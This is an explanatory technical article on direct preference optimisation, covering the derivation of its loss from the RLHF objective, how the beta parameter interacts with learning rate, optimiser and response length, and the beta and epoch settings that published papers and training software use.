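# Direct preference optimisation (DPO) as an offline baseline and its sensitivity to beta

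## Training a language model on a fixed set of preference pairs

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model to write the kind of response that people prefer. Each preference pair in its training data consists of a prompt, two responses to it, and a label showing which response a judge chose. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a longer procedure. RLHF first trains a separate model to score responses, then trains the language model to produce responses that score highly. DPO trains the language model directly on the pairs and generates no new text during training.

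Anyone who runs DPO has to choose how strongly to hold the model to its starting point and how long to train it. A positive number, beta, sets the strength of the hold, and a smaller beta makes it weaker. Lambert, in *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF, says that a large beta leaves the model almost where it began, while a small one lets it move freely and also over-optimise. Training length is usually measured in epochs, or full passes over the training data. *REBEL* (2024), a paper on a rival method, lists a beta of 0.05 and one epoch as its DPO settings for summarising Reddit posts. Lambert recalls that the DPO paper came out in May 2023 and that people needed until about the autumn to work out the right data and settings. The reason for keeping a model near its starting point is easiest to see in the older procedure, whose objective DPO inherits.

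### Supervised fine-tuning

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied that procedure to Reddit posts. In one of the posts a man of twenty has his first ever date the next day. He and a girl he met at a festival will cycle to the beach, and he wants to know what to bring and what to do there. The post is the prompt. Summary A mentions the first date, the cycling and his nerves. Summary B has him going to the beach with a girl he met a few days ago, and asks what to bring. (Both are real outputs, A from a model that had been through the whole procedure and B from one that had been through only its first stage. Treating them as a preference pair in which a labeller chose A is an illustration.)

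The first stage is supervised fine-tuning. A pretrained language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). In fine-tuning, the model is trained on posts paired with summaries written by the posters, which raises the probability of the tokens those people used. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) writes the probability of a whole response as the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. A summary of 30 tokens, each with probability 0.5, has a probability of about one in a billion. Because these products are so small, researchers work with the log-probability, which turns the product into a sum. For this summary, it is 30 times log 0.5, or about −20.8. Values nearer to zero mean likelier responses. A small change in the probability of each token can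 greatly change the probability of the response. If training raises each token's probability from 0.5 to 0.55, the log-probability rises by 2.9 and the summary becomes 17 times as likely.

At each training step, the program takes a batch of examples, computes how to change the model's parameters to reduce its error, and scales that change by a number called the learning rate. The DPO run in *REBEL* used a learning rate of 0.000003 and batches of 64 pairs. The dataset that Stiennon and colleagues released holds 64,832 comparisons, so one epoch, or full pass through the dataset, would take 1,013 steps at that batch size. How far the model moves from its starting point depends on the learning rate, the number of steps and beta, which complicates interpreting any experiment that varies only beta.

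From here on there are two copies of the fine-tuned model. One stays frozen as the reference model, and further training changes the other, called the policy.

### From preferences to a reward model

In the second stage labellers compare responses. They often disagree: in the summarisation data, labellers agreed with one another 72% of the time, and Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, report almost the same figure for a much wider range of prompts. A single label is thus weak evidence of which response is better. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, allows for this. It gives each response a numerical reward r and makes the choice a matter of probability:

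P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. Suppose summary A has a reward of 1.2 and summary B has a reward of 0.7. The gap of 0.5 gives A about a 62% chance of being preferred. A gap of 2 would give it an 88% chance. Adding ten to both rewards would not change these probabilities, because they depend only on the gap.

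No one observes these rewards, so a second network, the reward model, must estimate them. Stiennon and colleagues started from the fine-tuned language model, added an output layer that produces a single number, and trained the result to assign high probability to the labellers' choices. The loss for one comparison is −log σ(r(A) − r(B)) when the labeller chose A. It is 0.47 when r(A) − r(B) is 0.5, 0.13 when the difference is 2, and 2.13 when it is −2.

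Researchers already have to choose how many epochs to run when they train a reward model. Stiennon and colleagues trained theirs for one. Ouyang and colleagues found that theirs tended to overfit after a single epoch: it kept fitting the training comparisons more closely while its predictions on new ones got worse. Their labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, so when the researchers shuffled all the resulting pairs together, each response took part in several updates and even one pass was too much. Putting all the comparisons from a prompt into the same batch fixed the problem. The same team ran supervised fine-tuning for 16 epochs, because human ratings of the outputs kept improving even though the error on unseen examples began to rise after the first epoch. One epoch is therefore not a general rule for fine-tuning, and neither finding shows how many epochs to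 use for DPO, which applies a preference loss to the language model itself.

### The objective and its penalty

In the last stage the policy writes summaries, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes the high-scoring ones likelier. The aim is expected reward minus beta times a KL divergence:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

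E is the average over prompts x and over responses y that the policy π generates, and π_ref is the reference model. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. It is the average log-ratio of responses drawn from the policy, where a response's log-ratio is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. The divergence is zero if the two models give every response the same probability, and positive otherwise.

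Beta determines whether a summary's reward is large enough to offset the penalty for a large rise in its probability. Summary A has a reward of 1.2, and its log-ratio has risen to 2.9. At a beta of 0.05, the value Stiennon and colleagues used in their main runs, the penalty is about 0.14 and A still nets 1.06. At a beta of 0.5, the penalty is about 1.4 and A nets less than zero, while summary B, left at its original probability, would keep its full reward of 0.7.

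Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output and to keep its outputs close to those the reward model was trained on. The second reason matters more here, because the reward model was trained on a limited number of comparisons between fairly ordinary summaries, and its scores for anything very different are extrapolations. Reinforcement learning pushes the policy towards whatever scores highest, including text that the reward model scores highly by mistake.

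They tested this by training policies against an early version of their reward model with penalties of different strengths, then asking labellers to compare the results with the human-written summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, labellers rated them lower than the reward model predicted, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference. A policy that had reached a KL divergence of 250 began its summary of a post by someone who wants to learn gymnastics with "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". It used much the same phrases in its summaries of other posts.

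Overoptimisation occurs when true quality falls while the training objective, or a proxy score, keeps improving. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it using a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, which avoided paying for human labels at every point. The gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons, which the researchers used to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the proxies. As the KL divergence grew, the gold score rose, peaked and declined. Larger proxies and more comparisons softened the decline. Making four passes over the same comparisons instead of one did not change the gold score, but using four times as many comparisons improved it substantially.

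When Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. A stronger penalty made the policy stop sooner, much as ending the run early would have, and did not improve the gold score at a given distance. They warn that the finding may be sensitive to other training settings, and they studied PPO with a separate reward model, not DPO. Still, the result is a reason to choose beta and training length together.

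Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters. By their analysis, the attainable gain grows with the square root of the KL divergence until that divergence reaches roughly the logarithm of the number of comparisons, and going further risks overoptimisation. Over the range they tested, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the logarithm only about doubles, so 500 times the data would justify perhaps twice the KL divergence. The measured peaks fit the predicted curve closely, though for the smallest proxy another slow-growing curve fitted about as well. The experiments selected or reweighted sampled responses and did not train a policy, so applying the result to DPO is an inference.

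### Offline and online training

In RLHF, the reward model learns from a fixed set of comparisons, but the policy learns from responses it has just produced, which makes the last stage online. Offline training, which includes DPO in its original form, takes every response from a dataset that existed before training began. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) isolate this difference by keeping the loss the same and changing only where the responses come from.

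However, offline training gives the policy no feedback on the responses it generates. If an online policy drifts towards odd summaries, the reward model at least scores them, accurately or not, whereas offline the training signal is confined to the two stored responses (*Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization*, 2026). Overoptimisation can also occur without a separate reward model. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), lists DPO among the methods that show it.

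Tang and colleagues compared online and offline versions of IPO, a close relative of DPO, on four public datasets. Both versions improved and then deteriorated as the KL divergence grew, but the online version reached a higher peak on every dataset. It used no additional human labels, because the preference model that judged its responses was trained on the same pairs as the offline version. The researchers attributed the advantage to sampling from the current policy. Zhang (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, instead attributes much of it to the explicit preference model, and claims to recover most of the benefit offline by using one.

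*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes semi-online DPO, which falls between offline and online training. The model that generates responses receives the policy's latest parameters only once every set number of steps. If it receives them at every step, training is fully online. Developers also combine offline and online DPO. In *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on a family of open models, the larger model went through offline DPO and then online DPO, while the smaller one went through only online DPO.

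### Win rates and baselines

Reports on these methods mostly measure quality by win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the model's response to a fixed alternative, so 50% means parity. In the Reddit experiments, the alternative was the human-written summary. An RLHF model with 1.3 billion parameters won 61% of the time, while a supervised model ten times its size won 43%. The RLHF models won partly because they wrote longer summaries, and adjusting for length lowered their win rates by about five percentage points.

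The judge today is usually another language model, and its verdicts depend on its prompt. When Rafailov and colleagues compared summaries from DPO and PPO, GPT-4 preferred DPO's in 47% of cases when the prompt asked only which summary was better, and in 54% when it also asked which was more concise. Human judges preferred DPO's in 58%. A difference of a few points between two papers can therefore come entirely from how the summaries were judged.

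A baseline is an established method that researchers train on the same data as a new one to show how much the new one adds. Researchers often use DPO as a baseline. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* calls it a strong one because it keeps the restraining effect of a reference model without generating responses during training. But if the DPO run has a badly chosen beta or trains for too long, a new method can beat it by a wide margin without being any better than a well-tuned DPO.

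## What the DPO loss does and what beta changes

RLHF uses reinforcement learning to search for the policy that best balances reward against the KL penalty. DPO avoids this search by using a formula that gives the best policy exactly for any reward function. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula to express the reward in terms of the policy, which lets DPO train the policy directly on preference pairs.

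### The best policy for a given reward

The KL divergence is an average of log-ratios over the policy's own responses. For a given prompt, the RLHF objective is therefore the average of a single expression:

maximise E[r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))]

Dividing by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation. Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), the two terms merge into one:

minimise E[log(π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)))]

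This is almost a KL divergence between the policy and the expression in the denominator. However, that expression is not a probability distribution, because its values do not add up to 1 over all possible responses. Call their sum Z(x). Dividing by it gives a proper distribution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The quantity to minimise is now KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). The policy does not affect Z(x), and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore π*.

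The optimum multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(reward/beta) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, with reference probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards of 0, 0.1 and 0.2. At a beta of 0.5, the multipliers are 1, 1.22 and 1.49, and the optimal probabilities are about 0.54, 0.33 and 0.13, close to the reference. At a beta of 0.05, the multipliers are 1, 7.4 and 54.6, and the optimal probabilities are about 0.07, 0.27 and 0.66, so the response that was least likely under the reference becomes the most likely.

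The average reward is 0.05 under the reference model, 0.06 at the larger beta and 0.16 at the smaller one. Cutting beta tenfold increases the KL divergence roughly a hundredfold, from about 0.01 to 1.06. As beta approaches zero, the third response's probability approaches one, however small its advantage. Only the ratio of reward to beta appears in the formula, so halving beta has the same effect as doubling every reward.

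### From the optimum to a loss

Nobody can compute π* for a real language model, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^141 sequences of 30 tokens. DPO gets round this by solving the formula for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

In the example with a beta of 0.05, the third response has a log-ratio of about 1.89, and multiplying by beta gives 0.094. The Z term contributes 0.106, and the two add up to the reward of 0.2.

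The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Both contain the same β log Z(x), which cancels. The probability that a judge prefers the chosen response is then the logistic function of beta times the margin, where the margin m is the log-ratio of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. DPO puts the policy in place of the unknown optimum and trains it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss for one pair is

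L = −log σ(βm)

The DPO loss is the loss used to train a reward model in RLHF, with the reward model's score replaced by beta times the log-ratio, called the implicit reward. At the start of training the policy and the reference model are identical, so the margin is zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69, for every pair at every beta. Computing the loss takes four log-probabilities per pair. Two come from the frozen reference model, and Lambert advises computing these in advance, which cuts peak memory by about half.

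Leaving out Z(x) does not restrict which preferences the policy can represent. Rafailov and colleagues prove that if the reference model gives every response a positive probability, every reward function equals some policy's implicit reward plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and this term affects neither the preferences nor the optimal policy. DPO and RLHF therefore have the same optimum if the Bradley-Terry model is correct, the data are unlimited and cover all responses, and the policy can represent any distribution. Real datasets are finite and often have only one label per pair, in which case the loss may have no minimum at any finite margin.

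Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derived the minimum without assuming the Bradley-Terry model. They assume instead that the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt are independent draws from two distributions. The best policy then multiplies each response's reference probability by the following factor, before rescaling:

(probability among chosen responses / probability among rejected responses)^(1/β)

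If a response is twice as common among the chosen responses as among the rejected ones, DPO multiplies its probability under the reference model, before normalisation, by 4 at a beta of 0.5, about 1,000 at 0.1 and about a million at 0.05. These figures assume that chosen and rejected responses are drawn independently, which is a simplification, but they show that beta sets the exponent applied to any pattern in the dataset. A small beta therefore magnifies sampling noise along with real preferences.

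### What a training step does

The gradient of the loss for one pair, in the form Rafailov and colleagues give in the main text of their paper, is

∇L = −β · σ(r̂(rejected) − r̂(chosen)) · [∇ log π(chosen) − ∇ log π(rejected)]

where r̂ is the implicit reward. Training moves the parameters against the gradient, so the part in square brackets raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The logistic term is a weight between 0 and 1. It equals the probability, according to the implicit rewards, that a judge would have made the opposite choice. At a beta of 0.1, a pair with a margin of −20, which the policy ranks the wrong way round, has a weight of 0.88. The weight is 0.5 at a margin of zero, 0.12 at a margin of 20 and under 0.01 at a margin of 50. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs that the policy still gets wrong. Rafailov and colleagues found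 that a simpler version without the weight could make the model's output degenerate. (The last formula in their appendix on the gradient has the two rewards swapped, which would put the most weight on pairs the policy already ranks correctly.)

The loss depends only on the margin, which is the chosen response's log-ratio minus the rejected response's. The margin grows by 10 if the chosen response's log-ratio rises by 10 and the rejected response's stays the same, but also if the chosen response's falls by 5 and the rejected response's falls by 15. According to Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the documentation for an open-source implementation, the margin in practice usually grows because the rejected response becomes less likely, not because the chosen one becomes more likely.

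### The margin that a preference requires

Suppose that three out of four labellers would choose summary A over summary B. For the policy to express that 75% preference, beta times the margin has to equal ln 3, or about 1.10. The margin itself is ln 3 divided by beta:

| Beta | Margin for a 75% preference | Growth in the odds of chosen over rejected | Size of the starting gradient (β/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
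| 0.5 | 2.2 | 9-fold | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 11 | about 59,000-fold | 0.05 |
| 0.05 | 22 | about 3.5 billion-fold | 0.025 |
| 0.005 | 220 | about 3 × 10^95-fold | 0.0025 |

(The last column gives the gradient with respect to the margin.)

These factors build up over many tokens, so the probability of the average token changes much less. If both summaries have 30 tokens and contribute equally to a margin of 22, the average token in A becomes about 1.4 times as likely and the average token in B becomes less likely by the same factor.

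At a beta of 0.005 this even split is impossible. If each token of a 30-token summary starts with a probability of 0.5, the summary's log-ratio cannot exceed 20.8, the value at which its probability reaches 1. At least 199 of the required 220 would therefore have to come from making summary B less likely. If B started with the same token probabilities, each would have to fall from 0.5 to about 0.0007. The limit is higher for longer responses, and a 300-token response with the same starting probabilities could gain up to 208. But with a very small beta, the policy can still reach the required margin only by making the rejected response almost impossible.

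Beta also determines the margin at which the loss flattens. At the margin for a 75% preference, the pair's weight has fallen from 0.5 to 0.25. It falls to 0.05 at a margin of 29 when beta is 0.1 and at 59 when beta is 0.05, so with a smaller beta, training keeps pushing the two responses apart at larger margins.

### Beta and the size of the updates

Beta also multiplies the gradient. The gradient of the loss with respect to the margin m has size β σ(−βm), which is β/2 at the start of training. A smaller beta therefore makes the first updates weaker, even though the margin must grow larger to reach the same loss. The gradient at a beta of 0.1 starts out twice as large as at 0.05. The two are equal at a margin of about 17.6, and beyond that the smaller beta gives the larger gradient.

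This explains why descriptions of beta can seem to contradict one another. According to *SP^2DPO* (2026), which sets a separate beta for each pair, larger values produce stronger updates and smaller values keep the policy closer to the reference model. Hugging Face's documentation calls beta the strength of the preference signal in one place, and in another says that a higher beta means less deviation from the reference model. Describing a larger beta as strengthening updates fits the early part of a run, and describing it as limiting deviation fits later, once the loss has flattened.

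Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, separated the two effects experimentally. The main experiment used plain gradient descent on small random batches to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences. The learning rate stayed at 0.0002 while beta varied from 0.0005 to 0.3, and training ran for six epochs. In the first logged step, the ratio of gradient size to beta was constant to within about 2% over a twentyfold range of beta, as the formula predicts. A selection of the later results follows, with each run measured at its best epoch on held-out pairs:

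| Beta | KL divergence per token | Mean margin on held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.04 | 16 |
| 0.001 | 0.35 | 28 |
| 0.0025 | 1.00 | 152 |
| 0.01 | 0.54 | 75 |
| 0.04 | 0.13 | 29 |
| 0.075 | 0.07 | 22 |
| 0.3 | 0.01 | 12 |

From 0.3 down to 0.0025, the usual account holds: the smaller the beta, the further the policy moved. Below 0.0025 the relationship reversed, and at 0.0005 the policy hardly left the reference model. (These divergences are per token. Over a response of 200 tokens, a value of 1.00 adds up to about 200.)

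Kruzhilov explains the peak with a simple model in which training on a pair effectively stops when the gradient with respect to the margin falls below some tolerance τ. Setting β σ(−βm) equal to τ gives the stopping margin:

m = (1/β) log(β/τ − 1)

If beta is below 2τ, the gradient is under the tolerance from the first step and the policy never starts learning. The stopping margin is largest when beta is about 4.6τ and declines at higher values. The observed peak implies a τ of about 0.0006, so the policy should not learn when beta is below about 0.0012. The model reproduces the shape of the curve, but the measured average margins are only about a third of what it predicts. Kruzhilov estimated τ from the same runs that the model is meant to explain, so the good fit shows that the model is consistent with those runs but does not test it independently.

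In this experiment a beta of 0.05 was well inside the range where lowering beta moves the policy further. But the peak, the beta at which the policy moves furthest, depends on the learning rate. In Kruzhilov's model the tolerance is inversely proportional to the learning rate, so a learning rate about 18 times smaller would move the peak to roughly 0.05. With plain gradient descent at that learning rate, lowering beta from 0.05 would make the policy move less.

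#### Plain gradient descent and Adam

Plain gradient descent changes each parameter by the learning rate times the gradient, so halving beta halves the first step. Most DPO runs instead use Adam or its variant AdamW, the default in Hugging Face's implementation. These optimisers divide a running average of each parameter's gradient by the square root of a running average of its squared gradient. Beta multiplies the numerator and denominator equally, so that factor cancels out. It also cancels in RMSprop, which Rafailov and colleagues used, because RMSprop divides the gradient by the root of the average squared gradient.

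The cancellation is not exact, because Adam adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. If beta is so small that the gradients are no larger than this constant, the steps shrink with beta again. Kruzhilov estimated the value of beta at which the constant, assumed to have its common setting of 10^−8, halves the step. At the start of training, this value was about 0.0000007 for the Qwen3 model on UltraFeedback, a dataset of preferences labelled by AI, and about 0.00001 for another model and dataset. Both thresholds fell during training. With AdamW and six epochs on UltraFeedback, a run with a beta of 0.001 learned clearly, while runs at 0.000001 and below stayed close to the reference model. For betas in the usual range of 0.01 to 0.2, Adam removes the multiplier almost completely, so in an ordinary AdamW run beta acts through the target policy and the margin at which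 the loss flattens.

Gradient clipping can hide most of the difference that beta makes to the first training steps. Many training programs scale down any gradient whose overall length exceeds a limit, and Hugging Face's default limit is 1.0. Early in Kruzhilov's runs with plain gradient descent, the gradient had a length of about 9 at a beta of 0.075 and about 0.3 at 0.0025. A limit of 1.0 would cut the longer gradient to 1.0 and leave the shorter one unchanged.

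#### The centred-softplus loss

Kruzhilov proposes removing the multiplier from the loss itself. Dividing the DPO loss by beta and subtracting a constant gives

L_c = (1/β) log((1 + exp(−βm)) / 2)

The function log(1 + exp(z)) is called softplus, and the subtraction centres it so that the loss is zero when the margin is zero. For any positive beta, the new loss has the same minimum as the DPO loss. Its gradient with respect to the margin has size σ(−βm), which starts at 0.5 for every beta. Beta still determines where the loss flattens. As beta approaches zero, the loss becomes −m/2, a straight line that never flattens, and the runs that used this limit were less stable than the others.

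Under plain gradient descent, the centred loss produces the same updates as standard DPO if its learning rate is beta times the standard one. Kruzhilov confirmed this on HelpSteer3 with eight pairs of runs. The results were scored on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. After a correction for length, standard DPO won 54.7% of comparisons and the centred version 55.5%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Kruzhilov does not claim that the centred loss beats a well-tuned DPO.

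The centred loss is mainly useful for making runs with different betas comparable. Kruzhilov used it to train the Qwen3 model on UltraFeedback for six epochs at betas of 0.01 and 0.02, with the same learning rate. The length-corrected win rate was 49.4% at the smaller beta and 63.4% at the larger. Because the two runs started with gradients of equal size, the gap reflects beta's effect on the target and on the flattening of the loss. Equivalent runs with the standard loss scored 48.6% and 62.4%, and the policy with the smaller beta had moved about three times as far from the reference model in KL divergence.

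The loss on held-out pairs barely reflected this. From the end of the first epoch, the two standard runs' losses were within about 0.005 of each other. The standard loss depends only on beta times the margin, so a beta of 0.01 with a margin of 100 gives the same loss, 0.31, as a beta of 0.02 with a margin of 50. In a similar comparison on a noisier dataset, the losses differed by up to 0.03. Even so, a researcher who chooses beta by comparing DPO losses on held-out data may pick a policy that has moved several times further than necessary. Kruzhilov's experiments all used models of up to 4 billion parameters and trained only small added sets of weights, so the exact numbers may not carry over to larger models or to full fine-tuning.

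### Why beta does not fix the KL divergence

The DPO loss contains only the log-ratios of the two stored responses in each pair. Unlike the RLHF objective, it has no penalty on responses that the policy generates.

In the three-response example, suppose the dataset only compares the first two responses, whose reference probabilities are 0.6 and 0.3. A policy that gives them probabilities of 0.067 and 0.033, and gives the third response 0.9, has reduced both by the same factor. So the margin is still zero and the loss is still log 2 at any beta, as for the reference model, but the KL divergence has risen from zero to about 1.76. The loss doesn't push probability back from the third response, because no pair contains it. In a real model, what happens to responses outside the dataset depends on how the network generalises from those inside it.

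It is still fair to call beta a regulariser. For small values of βm, the centred loss is approximately −m/2 + βm²/8. The first term favours a larger margin, and the second penalises the squared margin in proportion to beta. However, this penalty applies to responses in the dataset. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (2024) shows that the gradient of the KL divergence matches that of a squared penalty on the policy's own samples. Reducing the penalty on dataset responses need not reduce the KL divergence. In a constructed example with one adjustable parameter, the penalty on dataset responses had several minima, some far from the reference model. The approximation also fails once βm is large, since the actual DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows.

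Lambert describes DPO's final KL divergence as static, meaning that the dataset and beta determine it in advance, whereas online reinforcement learning measures the KL penalty on new samples and can adjust its strength during training. This holds at the ideal optimum, but an actual run stops before reaching it. In Kruzhilov's experiments, a beta of 0.01 gave a divergence of 0.54 per token on HelpSteer3 and about 0.8 on UltraFeedback, where the learning rate was five times as high.

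Beta also depends on the noise in the labels. Kruzhilov shows that if labellers' choices vary more or less than the standard Bradley-Terry model assumes, DPO's beta equals the KL coefficient divided by the scale of that noise. Preference pairs alone are not enough to separate the KL coefficient from the noise scale. A small beta may therefore reflect a weak penalty or unreliable labels, and copying the KL coefficient from an RLHF run is justified only if rewards and noise are on the same scale.

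### Beta in length-normalised losses

Some methods that resemble DPO use betas of 1, 5 or 10 because their losses are length-normalised, not because they regularise extremely strongly. DPO sums log-probabilities over all the tokens in a response, and the resulting margins can run to tens or hundreds. A length-normalised loss divides each sum by the number of tokens, which makes the margins far smaller, so beta has to be larger to have the same effect.

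*SimPO* (2024) introduced the best-known loss of this type. Its reward for a response is beta times the average log-probability per token, with no reference model, and the chosen response's reward must exceed the rejected one's by a set target, γ. *ξ-DPO* (2026) examines what beta does in this loss, leaving the target aside. When the chosen response's average is 0.5 higher, the pair still contributes to the gradient at a beta of 5, with a weight of 0.076, but at a beta of 10 the weight is 0.007 and the gradient is close to zero. In standard DPO with a beta of 0.05, a margin of 0.5 barely changes the weight from its starting value of 0.5.

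If both responses have the same length, dividing the length-normalised beta by the number of tokens in each response gives the equivalent beta for standard DPO. For 200-token responses, a length-normalised beta of 10 corresponds to 0.05 in standard DPO. For 30-token summaries, a standard beta of 0.05 corresponds to a length-normalised beta of 1.5. No single conversion is exact when the two responses differ in length. The conversion also covers only the scale of beta, since SimPO drops the reference model and adds a target reward margin.

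The best length-normalised beta should therefore depend on response length, and some evidence suggests it does. *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO* (2024) tested a range of betas for DPO, for a length-normalised version of DPO that keeps the reference model, and for SimPO. Lower values of SimPO's beta worked better on average, and the paper recommends 1.0 to 1.5, with a γ of about 1.2. It suggests that low values did well because the responses in its training data differed in average length from those in the original SimPO experiments. For length-normalised DPO, the search started with the range used for SimPO, and extending it to lower values helped.

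Hugging Face's implementation offers a length-normalised loss, but its default beta is 0.1 whichever loss the user selects. With 200-token responses, switching to the normalised loss without changing beta is like running standard DPO with a beta of 0.0005. AdamW would mask the smaller gradients, but the loss would hardly flatten at any margin the policy could reach.

Beta has another meaning in IPO, the relative of DPO that Tang and colleagues used to compare online and offline training. IPO penalises the squared distance between the margin and a target of 1/(2β), which is 10 at a beta of 0.05 and 100 at 0.005. As in DPO, a smaller beta allows the policy to move further, but in IPO it also makes the first updates larger, because the starting gradient is proportional to 1/β, as Kruzhilov calculates. Unlike DPO's loss, IPO's rises again if the margin exceeds the target.

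## Which beta and how many epochs published work uses

The original DPO paper and Hugging Face's training software both use a default beta of 0.1, and Hugging Face's software trains for three epochs by default. Researchers sometimes treat a beta of 0.05 and one epoch as the standard setup instead. Some earlier research has used this combination, but the reasons for it mostly have to be inferred.

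The settings in the table come from four research papers and three guides to training software. In *Structured Style-Rewrite with Chain-of-Thought Planning for Low-Resource Character Dialogue*, Zhu (2026) trained a small Qwen model to rewrite plain Chinese sentences in the voice of fictional characters. *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes the training of the open Apertus models, which have 8 and 70 billion parameters. Among the guides, Thinking Machines' *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)* covers Tinker, a service for fine-tuning language models, and Amazon's SageMaker AI documentation covers a similar service.

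| Source | Date | Task | Beta | Epochs | Learning rate (millionths) | Beta tuned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues | 2023 | Dialogue | 0.1 | – | 1 | Hardly |
| Rafailov and colleagues | 2023 | Reddit summaries | 0.5 | – | 1 | Hardly |
| Rafailov and colleagues | 2023 | Film reviews | 0.05, 0.1, 1, 5 | Until convergence | 1 | Varied, no winner picked |
| *REBEL* | 2024 | Reddit summaries | 0.05 | 1 | 3 | – |
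| Zhu | 2026 | Character dialogue | 0.1 | 150 steps | 0.5 | No |
| Xu and colleagues, offline search | 2026 | General assistant | 0.01 to 1 (best: 0.05) | – | 0.05 to 1 (best: 0.5) | Yes |
| Xu and colleagues, final offline run | 2026 | General assistant | 25, length-normalised | 1 | 1 | Yes, on an earlier 8B model |
| Xu and colleagues, final online runs | 2026 | General assistant | 0.1 | 1 | 5 (8B), 2.5 (70B) | Not for the 8B model |
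| Hugging Face | Current | Any | 0.1 | 3 | 1 | Software default |
| Thinking Machines | Current | Any | 0.1 | – | 1 to 10 | Suggested start |
| Amazon | Current | Any | 0.001 to 0.1 | 1 to 100 | 0.5 to 100 | Permitted range |

(A learning rate of 1 in the table means 0.000001. Dashes mark unknown values.)

### The original paper

By default, Rafailov and colleagues used a beta of 0.1 and batches of 64 pairs, and raised the learning rate from zero to 0.000001 over the first 150 steps. They list no default number of epochs. With these settings they trained a model of 2.8 billion parameters on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, which holds 170,000 dialogues that each end in a pair of responses. For Reddit summaries they raised beta to 0.5, without giving a reason, and left everything else the same. They say they did not meaningfully tune beta for summarisation, so their results may underestimate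 what DPO can do.

The researchers used a beta of 0.05 only in their third experiment, where they trained DPO with betas of 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5. The task was to continue a film review from its first few tokens so that the review was positive. For each of 25,000 openings, they sampled four continuations and ranked them with a sentiment classifier, which gave six pairs per opening and 150,000 in total. They measured the average reward and the KL divergence every 100 training steps.

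The experiment compared how much reward each method earned at a given distance from the reference model, and DPO earned more than PPO at every distance. The four betas only had to spread the runs over a range of distances, and the researchers did not pick a best one. The labels were also unusually clean because they always favoured the continuation that the classifier scored as more positive, whereas the people who judged Reddit summaries often disagreed with one another. A beta that suits the classifier's labels may not suit human ones.

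Rafailov and colleagues say that DPO matched or beat strong alternatives with "almost no tuning of hyperparameters". At a beta of 0.5, its summaries beat the human-written ones in about 61% of comparisons, against 57% for PPO. In the film-review experiment they gave PPO extra tuning, and DPO still did better. This is good evidence that DPO can work well without a hyperparameter search, at least on these tasks and with models of up to 6 billion parameters. The summarisation and dialogue results each come from a single beta, so they do not show that beta makes little difference.

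The paper's only support for short training comes from its dialogue experiment. DPO reached its best win rate fairly early, then stayed roughly level with a slight fall later on. In their conclusion, Rafailov and colleagues ask whether this fall was due to overoptimisation, but they don't answer the question. Training past the peak brought no benefit in this run, but it also did little harm, so the result is weak evidence for a strict limit of one epoch.

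### Software defaults

Hugging Face's DPO trainer has the same default beta and peak learning rate as the original paper. Its default of three epochs comes from the general set of training options that the trainer builds on. The trainer's documentation lists the defaults that Hugging Face changed for DPO, which include the learning rate, reduced from 0.00005, but not the number of epochs.

The default settings can produce a very long run. With the default batch of 8 pairs per device, three epochs of the Reddit comparisons on a single GPU would take about 24,300 steps, 24 times as many as one epoch with batches of 64. A researcher who reports using "the default settings" may therefore have used the original paper's beta with a very different training schedule.

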